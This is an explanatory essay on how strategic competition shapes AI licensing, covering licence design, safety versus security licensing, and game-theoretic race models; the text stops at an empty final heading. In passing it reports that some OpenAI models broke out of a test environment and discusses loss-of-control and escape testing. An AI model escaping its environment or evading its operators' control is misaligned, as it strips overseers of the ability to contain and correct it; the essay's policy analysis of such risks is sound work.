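# How strategic competition shapes the adoption and design of AI licensing

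## What an AI licence is and what counts as a race

Under AI licensing, a developer must get permission from a public authority before it trains, releases or exports an AI model. Proposals usually cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments already license new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear power plants, and in 2023 several US senators and heads of AI companies called for something similar for AI. China has an approval system for generative AI services. The United States has no licensing statute, though since June 2026 federal officials have in practice decided when some models reach the public.

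Strategic competition is rivalry in which each side judges its own choices by their effect on its position relative to the other. It affects licensing because getting a licence takes time and money, and a government or company that thinks it is in a race will consider what its rival might do in the meantime. This can weaken or strengthen the case for licensing. Officials who fear a foreign rival may refuse to slow their own companies, or they may impose a licence to keep the rival from getting a powerful model. A company may favour a licence that its competitors would find harder to get. People often confuse these cases in public debate, partly because they use both "licence" and "race" loosely.

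### Permission in advance

A licensing rule makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it, and allows the authority to refuse. A developer that releases its model before getting approval breaks the law under licensing, even if it has met every duty to file, test and publish and has harmed nobody. The same release would be lawful under the arrangements that people most often confuse with licensing.

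| Arrangement | What the developer must do before release | Can it lawfully release without official consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority that the model exists | Yes, once it has filed |
| Transparency duty | Publish or report safety information | Yes, once it has disclosed |
| Mandatory testing | Run tests, or let someone else run them | Yes, once the tests are complete |
| Liability | Nothing, but it may have to pay for harm later | Yes |
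| Voluntary pre-release review | Nothing, but it may offer the government early access | Yes |
| Licensing | Obtain consent | No |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, lists voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting and audits as separate ways for a regulator to learn about frontier models. None of them requires the regulator's approval before a model is released. Mandatory testing comes closest to licensing, and the difference is who judges the result. A law that makes developers test for dangerous biological knowledge and publish the score creates a testing duty, but if an official must also accept the score before release, it creates a licence, even if the statute doesn't call it one.

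Liability differs most from licensing, because a court acts only after someone has suffered harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, treats the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of seven factors in designing any AI rule. The usual argument for prevention is that the harm could be severe. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that supporters of licensing worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too grave to address only after they happen.

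American administrative law uses the word more broadly. The U.S. Code (2020) counts a registration, a charter or a membership as a "license", and its definition of "licensing" includes suspension and revocation as well as the first grant. A lawyer could therefore call a plain register of models a licensing scheme. The narrower meaning suits questions about competition better, because a developer in a hurry worries about officials who can refuse permission. A licensing statute would also face lawsuits in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines possible challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

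Officials can sometimes refuse a model's release even though no licensing law gives them that power. In June 2026 a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, but expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials had agreed. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, argues that these steps amount to a licence. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own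 launch announcement supports its account of the delay. "De facto licensing" fairly describes a practice in which developers need official consent that no law requires.

### What the licence covers and how strict it is

A licensing scheme must specify what it licenses. Smith divides frontier development into three stages (assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it) and notes that a government could require a licence at any of them. Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, while OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence could also cover the whole process, or a release licence could set conditions on how the model was trained. Smith warns against regulating release alone, because a competing country could steal a model from a poorly guarded data centre before its developer applied for a release licence. Other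 schemes might license a company as a whole, a particular use such as medical diagnosis, or an export.

Scope is the set of developers, models and activities that a licensing rule covers. Stringency is how much the rule demands and how long it can delay a release. Enforcement is how officials find and punish breaches, and how much discretion they have.

*Certified Safe* (2024) illustrates these choices with a detailed plan for approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of safety experiments. The plan copies the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) procedure for certifying new types of aircraft, with an imagined Federal AI Administration as the regulator.

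A developer first reports how much computation it intends to use in training. If the total is below 10²⁶ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps), the process requires nothing further. Above that figure, the developer needs authorisation to train. Its application must describe the model and its data, the training timeline, the safety measures and the security of the data centre, and must forecast what the model will be able to do at set points during training. If the model's capabilities far exceed the forecast, the regulator can pause training. While training continues, the developer and the regulator draw up requirements for release and a plan for testing whether the model meets them. The developer then runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. A successful applicant receives a certificate that sets out the conditions for lawful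 deployment. Inspections continue after release, and the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The threshold sets the scope, and in 2024 it excluded every existing model. It is harder to decide how strict the requirements should be. FAA rules can be exact. For example, they require a two-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the take-off surface. *Certified Safe* ranks writing a comparable list for AI, and proving that a model satisfies it, among its hardest unsolved problems. Just Security, a law and policy journal, gives a reason in its discussion of drug-style approval. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, but a model's behaviour depends on later fine-tuning, its users and the systems it connects to.

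Stringency also depends on how long approval takes. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new drug. Amendments in 1962 raised this to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness, and reviews now take six to ten months. *Certified Safe* tries to save time by having officials and developers plan the tests during training, which lasts several months anyway. Although it favours licensing, it lists the effect of regulatory delay on America's lead in AI as a "deep" challenge, one that needs much more work before the scheme could succeed.

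Large training runs are difficult to hide from regulators because few data centres can carry them out. Rules on finished models are easier to evade, since a firm could copy a model and use it internally without approval, or show inspectors one model and deploy another. *Certified Safe* cites the precedent of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators got the explanation from an employee who defied instructions, which is why the plan emphasises protecting whistleblowers. *Certified Safe* adds that a regulator with the power to order recalls would control release decisions even without a formal approval step. A recall power is not strictly a licence, since release is lawful until the order arrives, but a firm that expects a recall has good reason to seek the regulator's approval before release.

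### Licensing companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should apply to companies rather than models. The rules would cover a company once it spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

Their main target is the computation threshold, which was a reasonable proxy for danger while bigger training runs produced better models. But o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent reasoning about each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed later that month. Computation is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether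 a developer should include the computation that generated synthetic training data, or count a run twice if it failed halfway and had to restart. A rule that took effect when a model showed dangerous behaviour would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

Some risks also come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because a bank's own conduct can make a sound product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

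They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this. The gap matters for international rivalry because some of the developers outside the rule may be foreign ones that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The American framework of 2026 has a similar gap. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it leaves out open models and relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not suit laboratories in adversarial nations.

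Company-based regulation may or may not involve licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure duties to the operating licences and continuous inspection used for nuclear plants, without choosing among them. With a company licence, a developer would not have to wait for separate approval of each release. But withdrawing the licence could stop everything the company does, so officials who want the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals may never dare to do it.

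The criticism of computation thresholds seems right, and *Certified Safe* lists their decay as a deep problem. But that criticism does not rule out permits for individual models, since a regulator could choose the models in some other way. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid in which one very large training run brings the whole company under the rules, which they think could be a sensible intermediate step.

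### Safety licensing and security licensing

Safety licensing aims to protect the public from accidents, misuse or loss of control over a model, while security licensing aims to keep a capability away from foreign rivals or hostile users. They are easiest to tell apart by their grounds for refusal. A safety regulator turns down a model that fails its tests, whoever wants to use it, whereas a security regulator may turn down a model because it works well and the wrong people would get it.

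The June 2026 action against Anthropic was security licensing in this sense. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes it as a federal ban on foreigners using the Claude Fable 5 model, so the restriction depended on who the user was.

In practice the two kinds overlap, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous at home and can also be used as a weapon abroad. *Certified Safe* makes protection against theft a condition of its training permit, and Smith wants any licence to require secure facilities and controls against insider threats. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered". A government could use the results of such tests for either purpose.

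In the United States, security licensing and safety licensing have different legal starting points. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes that a robust regime for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation. The existing powers it finds promising include the Defense Production Act and the Export Administration Regulations, which deal with defence supply and exports. A president can therefore go some way towards security licensing without Congress, while safety licensing needs a new law, which Congress has not passed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law yet requires that a developer's safety practices be adequate to the risks.

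### Three invented schemes

Suppose a country has a registration system that requires developers to enter every large model in a public register before release, and the office running it cannot refuse an entry. A developer that doesn't file breaks the law, but one that files can release its model immediately. If developers had to wait for a registration number before release, and the office could withhold that number, the registration would be a licence.

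Suppose the law requires developers to give each model to a government laboratory for a 30-day test. The laboratory writes a report but cannot veto release. This is mandatory pre-release review. The developer must wait until the test ends but may then release the model even if the report is damning. It still loses a month, so in a close contest it may dislike the test nearly as much as a licence. If another department can use an export order to block any model that did badly, developers will start to treat the end of the test as a decision on release, and the review will have become de facto licensing. A rule that allowed release after 30 days unless the laboratory objected would be a licence from the start, with silence counting as consent, as under the drug law of 1938.

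The final case is a permit that a developer must hold to offer a model, and that lapses if the model fails a later test. This is licensing, because offering the model without the permit is unlawful. The lapse is automatic, so officials have no discretion to spare a national champion or punish a company they dislike. Tests of how easily the model escapes its operators' control suggest a safety licence, and tests of whether customers abroad can reach the model suggest a security licence.

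### Four meanings of "race"

Companies race for customers, and the race starts again with every release. *Certified Safe* argues that this pressure rewards firms for releasing products before vetting them properly, and cites a report that OpenAI pushed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that any company can win for good, since many users switch between models based on cost and convenience, and the ranking of the top models changes from month to month. A national licence can at least bind all the companies that sell in the same country, so that any delay it causes falls on each of them.

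States compete for military and economic power, and no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Arbel and Tokson argue against calling this competition a race because knowledge spreads so quickly. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Anthropic has reported that Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and trained their own models on the answers. But leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because the know-how depends on factories and manufacturing experience. A 30-day wait for a licence gives up part of an advantage that was going to fade anyway, but if the whole advantage lasts four months, 30 days is a quarter of it.

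A race in the strict sense has a finish, after which the loser cannot catch up. The White House suggested this kind of race when it compared AI to the space race in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, so the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival or disable it permanently. They consider one serious counter-argument, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that could build better AI might turn a small lead into a growing one. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. If they are wrong and self-improvement compounds faster than rivals can copy it, a few weeks could matter enormously, and the competitive objection to any waiting period becomes far stronger. The safety argument for a waiting period also becomes far stronger, because the system would be the kind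 that Arbel and Tokson think nobody yet knows how to control.

The word can also mean only that one side believes the other is racing. That belief is enough to change policy, because officials act on their estimate of a rival and seldom know what it is really doing. For example, a government considering a 30-day test may accept the delay if it thinks foreign developers are working at an ordinary pace. If it comes to believe they are rushing, it will probably drop the test as too risky, although nothing abroad has changed. The rival government then sees the test disappear and spending rise, takes this as proof of a race, and drops its own precautions, which makes the first government's belief true.

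Arbel and Tokson call such a self-fulfilling belief a "hyperstition" and connect it to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another and both end up less safe. They argue for this mechanism but do not measure it. It works only if each side can see the other's moves and reads them as hostile, and some governments would have cut regulation anyway for domestic reasons. Arbel and Tokson also observe that laboratories can use talk of a race to excuse neglecting safety. The belief can favour stricter rules too, because a government convinced that a rival is racing has as much reason to require an export licence for its best models as to drop a safety test.

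## When rivals would accept a licence: a simple model

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when a rival's behaviour should change a government's decision about licensing. A small example with invented numbers illustrates most of the reasoning, first for two companies under one regulator and then for two states with no regulator above them.

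### Two developers under one regulator

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can develop its model safely, which costs 5, or unsafely, which costs nothing. If both make the same choice, they split the prize. An unsafe developer is faster and always beats a safe one, but it runs a 30 percent risk of an accident that destroys whatever it has won.

Two safe developers each win 50 and pay 5, which leaves each with 45. Two unsafe developers also win 50 each but keep it only 70 percent of the time, so each averages 35. If an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer wins the full 100 and keeps it 70 percent of the time, for an average of 70. The safe developer wins nothing and loses the 5 it paid.

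| A developer's average payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 45 | −5 |
| It is unsafe | 70 | 35 |

A developer that cuts corners gains 25 if its rival is safe (70 instead of 45) and 40 if its rival is unsafe (35 instead of −5). Each therefore chooses to be unsafe whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 35 when they could have had 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is each player's best choice regardless of what the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same definition but disputes that AI development fits it.

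If a regulator punishes unsafe development, a developer's choice depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected penalty is above 25, developing safely is the best response to a safe rival. If it is above 40, developing safely is best whatever the rival does.

If the expected penalty is between 25 and 40, both developers may comply or neither may, depending on what each expects the other to do. With an expected penalty of 30, a developer whose rival is safe gets 45 by being safe and 40 by being unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, it gets −5 by being safe and 5 by being unsafe. It will therefore choose safety only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

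Refusing a licence can be more effective than a fine because it also gives the market to the competitor. Suppose the regulator detects and refuses some fraction of unsafe models, and the remaining developer takes the whole prize. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer's expected payoff is then 70 times its chance of getting a licence. This falls below the 45 it would get by being safe once the regulator catches about 36 percent of unsafe models. The threshold against an unsafe rival is also about 36 percent, since a safe developer now takes the whole prize whenever the regulator refuses its rival.

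Both developers would gain from an effective rule, which is one reason a company might ask for a licence that also binds its competitors. Restraint by one company alone does much less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace by itself, the others slow only part of the way. These figures describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts.

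Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. The audits could reduce risk, but in the model they do not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from going faster as it would without them.

### Two states with no common regulator

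When the players are states, nobody can fine the one that cuts corners on safety. Each state decides whether to license its own developer, and a licence forces that developer to be safe. The state receives its developer's payoff, but an accident in either country now also reduces each state's payoff by D, for example through damage to shared computer networks. A second accident adds no further loss. The chance of at least one accident is 30 percent if one developer is unsafe and 51 percent if both are (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

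| A state's average payoff | Rival licenses | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It licenses | 45 | −5 − 0.3D |
| It does not | 70 − 0.3D | 35 − 0.51D |

If the rival licenses, a state should license too when 45 is more than 70 − 0.3D, or when D is above about 83. If the rival does not, licensing is better only when −5 − 0.3D is more than 35 − 0.51D. This means 0.21D must exceed 40, so D must be above about 190.

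Below 83 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither licenses. Above 190 each licenses even if the other does not, because a one-sided licence removes enough danger to be worth losing the prize. Between 83 and 190 they are in an assurance game, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does. Joint licensing and joint refusal are both stable there, since neither state would gain by switching alone.

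In an assurance game, a state's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to license. With D = 100, if the rival licenses, licensing yields 45 and refusing yields 40, a gain of 5 from licensing. If the rival does not, licensing yields −35 and refusing yields −16, a loss of 19. Licensing is therefore worthwhile when 5 times the chance that the rival licenses exceeds 19 times the chance that it does not, which requires the rival's chance of licensing to be above 19/24, or about 79 percent.

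| Cost of a disaster to each state (D) | How likely the rival must be to license |
|---|---|
| 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 120 | 57% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 180 | 7% |

Two officials can agree on the value of AI, the chance of an accident and the damage it would do, and still disagree about licensing because one thinks the rival is 85 percent likely to reciprocate and the other thinks 70 percent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence but, like Arbel and Tokson, warn that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling. In the example, a state's belief about its rival affects its choice only when D is between 83 and 190.

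The figures depend on strong simplifications. The players are equally able, choose once and at the same time, know all the odds, and care only about average results. A licence costs 5 and always works. If two accidents did twice the damage of one, the upper threshold would fall from 190 to 133, and the confidence needed at D = 100 would fall from 79 to 67 percent. So the existence of a middle range is more reliable than its exact limits. The published models relax some of these assumptions, and a few reach different conclusions about licensing.

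### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses any safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its project succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

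Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. More enmity or more teams therefore mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances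 of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

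Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If a rule forces every team to full safety, the most capable team wins and the disaster risk drops to zero, so the leader has no reason to fear the rule. If the rule binds only the leader, the leader loses to any rival that cuts safety by more than the leader's advantage in capability. A country that adopts a licence alone can therefore still win if it is far ahead, but risks losing if its rival is close behind.

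The result about information is more awkward for licensing, because regulators collect and sometimes publish facts about what models can do, and teams that learn they are nearly level have more reason to gamble. But a newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that disclosure can help. In it, two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The models differ mostly in timing. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses only once, so it can't use what it learns about a rival to reward that rival's caution. Licensing goes on for years, so the newer model is the better guide, though a regulator might still have reason to keep exact test scores confidential.

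### When a rule costs more than it saves

The worked example also assumes that nobody inherits the prize after an accident. If a surviving developer could take over the whole market, at least one of two unsafe developers would survive 91 percent of the time, and each would get 45.5 on average, slightly more than the 45 they get when both are safe. The developers would then no longer have a dilemma, so the case for a licence would rest on harm to other people.

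In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine when a safety rule helps or hurts. They simulate a population of developers who meet in races and tend to copy whoever does well. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its opponent's last move. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

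In a short race, the final prize outweighs any earnings along the way. Unsafe pairs collect prizes s times as fast as safe pairs but keep only a fraction 1 − p of them, so developers are better off all being safe than all being unsafe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer also takes prizes from safe ones.

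If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds for risk are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without a rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they choose to be unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe, so a rule helps. Below 33 percent, a safety rule does more harm than good because it delays benefits that justify the risk.

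The 30 percent risk in the worked example would fall just inside the range where Han and colleagues find that a rule does harm, since 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. Yet in the example, a rule left two developers better off by 10 each. The results differ because Han and colleagues treat speed as valuable in itself, whereas in the example it only decides who gets the prize. Much of the disagreement about licensing is over which assumption is right. A licence does far more social harm if a month's delay means a month without new medicines than if it mainly changes which company sells them.

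In long races, where the final prize is remote, developers depend on income from intermediate products and mostly behave safely. If accidents are also fairly unlikely, developers can be too cautious for their collective good, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less. Adding competitors widens the range of conditions under which developers' choices conflict with their common interest. In short races with many competitors, there are no conditions under which safety prevails voluntarily, because a large group is likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

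Social welfare in the model is only the average payoff of the racers. An extension spreads the damage from an accident among them but still leaves out people outside the race. Including those people would shrink the zone in which regulation does harm, perhaps by a lot.

### When a state would hold back alone

Since 2024, researchers have built several models in which the players are governments. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less weight to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so the model can't represent a government that misjudges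 its rival's fears.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Winning looks attractive if it brings a decisive military advantage and governments put survival first, but they argue that these same assumptions make a race likely to end in war or loss of control. In the worked example, they think D is well above 83. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

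*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two states to study a moratorium on superintelligence, and it is the closest published model to the worked example. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. If both pause, one still wins eventually, so pausing resembles strict safety licensing more than a permanent ban.

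Let C be the cost of losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner stays in control. P is the chance that a state loses when both make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. A state then has two thresholds:

- It pauses if its rival pauses when C > WP(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1.
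- It pauses even if its rival races when C > sWP(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest between equal states with little uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), each state would match a rival's pause if losing control were at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but would pause alone only if it were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure anyone can win has less reason to take the risk.

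The worked example assumes identical players, so it misses what can happen when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader would pause against a racing rival once C passed about 1.4, whereas the laggard would keep racing against a paused leader until C reached about 3.6. When C is between those values, the leader pauses alone and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A leading country can therefore be right to fear that its rival won't reciprocate, yet restraint may still be its best choice.

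Models in which the players can react to each other also produce a middle range. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. If capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The firms may race constantly or keep pace with safety. Only racing can last when the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only keeping pace can last when it is above (1 − g)α. Between those two levels, either can last.

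With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger level of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which suggests that a government can make a licence easier to accept by paying for better tests. The players are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

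*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that can't be sure whether their rival is rational or a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how much they trust that the rival is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm would change on its own) ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, endless racing between rational firms becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring doesn't always help. If firms can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped, each may wait for the other to stop first, in which case neither stops.

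In the worked example, a one-sided licence reduces the total risk from 51 to 30 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how such a licence could raise the total risk instead. In its scenario, a follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leading country sets a monthly ceiling on risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls. But the ceiling slows the leader mostly in the late stages, when the systems are most powerful, and the global risk rises because the follower catches up with the leader while having less safety knowledge.

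This is a more serious objection to licensing alone than the loss of commercial advantage, because it applies even to a government that cares only about safety. The objection depends on the follower continuing to race and on the assumed speeds. A verified mutual pause would avoid the problem as long as each side had time to respond to cheating.

### Developers that can move

In all these models, developers stay where they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the reasons AI is harder to govern without international coordination. Adding relocation to the worked example changes the result considerably.

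Suppose developers can move freely to a state that does not require a licence, and each state counts the profits of every developer in its territory. If only one state requires a licence, both developers end up in the other state and both are unsafe. The licensing state gets no profit and still faces a 51 percent chance of disaster, for a payoff of −0.51D. Without a licence requirement, it would have kept its own developer and received 35 − 0.51D. Being the only state to license therefore lowers its payoff by 35 however large D is, so the threshold of 190 no longer applies and no level of shared danger is enough to make a state license first.

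Joint licensing, however, becomes easier to maintain. A state that abandons it attracts both developers and collects 70 but takes on the 51 percent risk, so leaving makes it worse off once D is above about 49. At D = 100, licensing is worthwhile for a state that thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to license, compared with 79 percent when developers can't move.

A government can avoid much of this by licensing sales in its market, wherever the developer is based. A developer then gains nothing by moving unless it can do without those customers. Such a licence would have considerable reach if it were American or European, but it would not stop a developer abroad from causing an accident that crosses borders.

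Little has been published on competition between regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, AI creators and regulators, calls it essential to model competition between regulatory blocs more explicitly, but leaves this to later research. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem within one jurisdiction, where a company makes a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it. A weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement would. A government risks this outcome if it exempts its frontier developers to keep them competitive and regulates only the businesses that use their models.

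### The missing measurements

Nobody knows which range the real world is in. The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model draws on surveys of AI researchers, and Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario. Neither figure is a measurement, and D is even harder to estimate because it combines events as different as a large cyberattack and human extinction. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulation.

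The models also treat a licence as either in place or not, so a legislature can't use them to decide where to set a computation threshold or whether a 30-day review is too long. And they treat each state as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues admit that an American government is also trying to win the next election and may choose a policy that makes little sense in the international game.

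A government's refusal to license also does not show why it refused. It may put its loss from an accident at only 50, or it may put the loss at 100 but doubt that its rival would follow. Better evidence of danger could persuade the first government, while the second would need some assurance about its rival.

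## The argument that licensing means losing to China

Many American politicians argue that strict AI rules would let China overtake the United States. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Arbel and Tokson report Vice President J.D. Vance's warning that if America pauses AI development to work on safety, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control.

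The argument came up again in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and several AI executives called for slower development. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). A few days later, he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, but that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to (NEPM, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

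None of these remarks was about a licence in particular, but a licence makes developers wait, so the argument applies to it. In its strongest form it goes like this. The country with the best AI gets the military and economic benefits first, and it has the most say over how the world uses the technology. The American lead is only a few months. A licence would use up some of that time while Chinese developers carried on, and a country that has fallen behind can't make anyone else's AI safe. This follows only if four premises are true:

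- The United States can keep a lead if it moves fast enough.
- Licensing would slow its developers enough to matter.
- Nothing would slow Chinese developers in the same way.
- Being first adds more to national security than lightly governed release takes away.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls the policy based on these beliefs the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that the rivalry is real but asks whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise. He disputes the premises about keeping a lead, the burden of rules and the security benefit, and discusses China's own restraints only briefly.

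### How long a lead lasts

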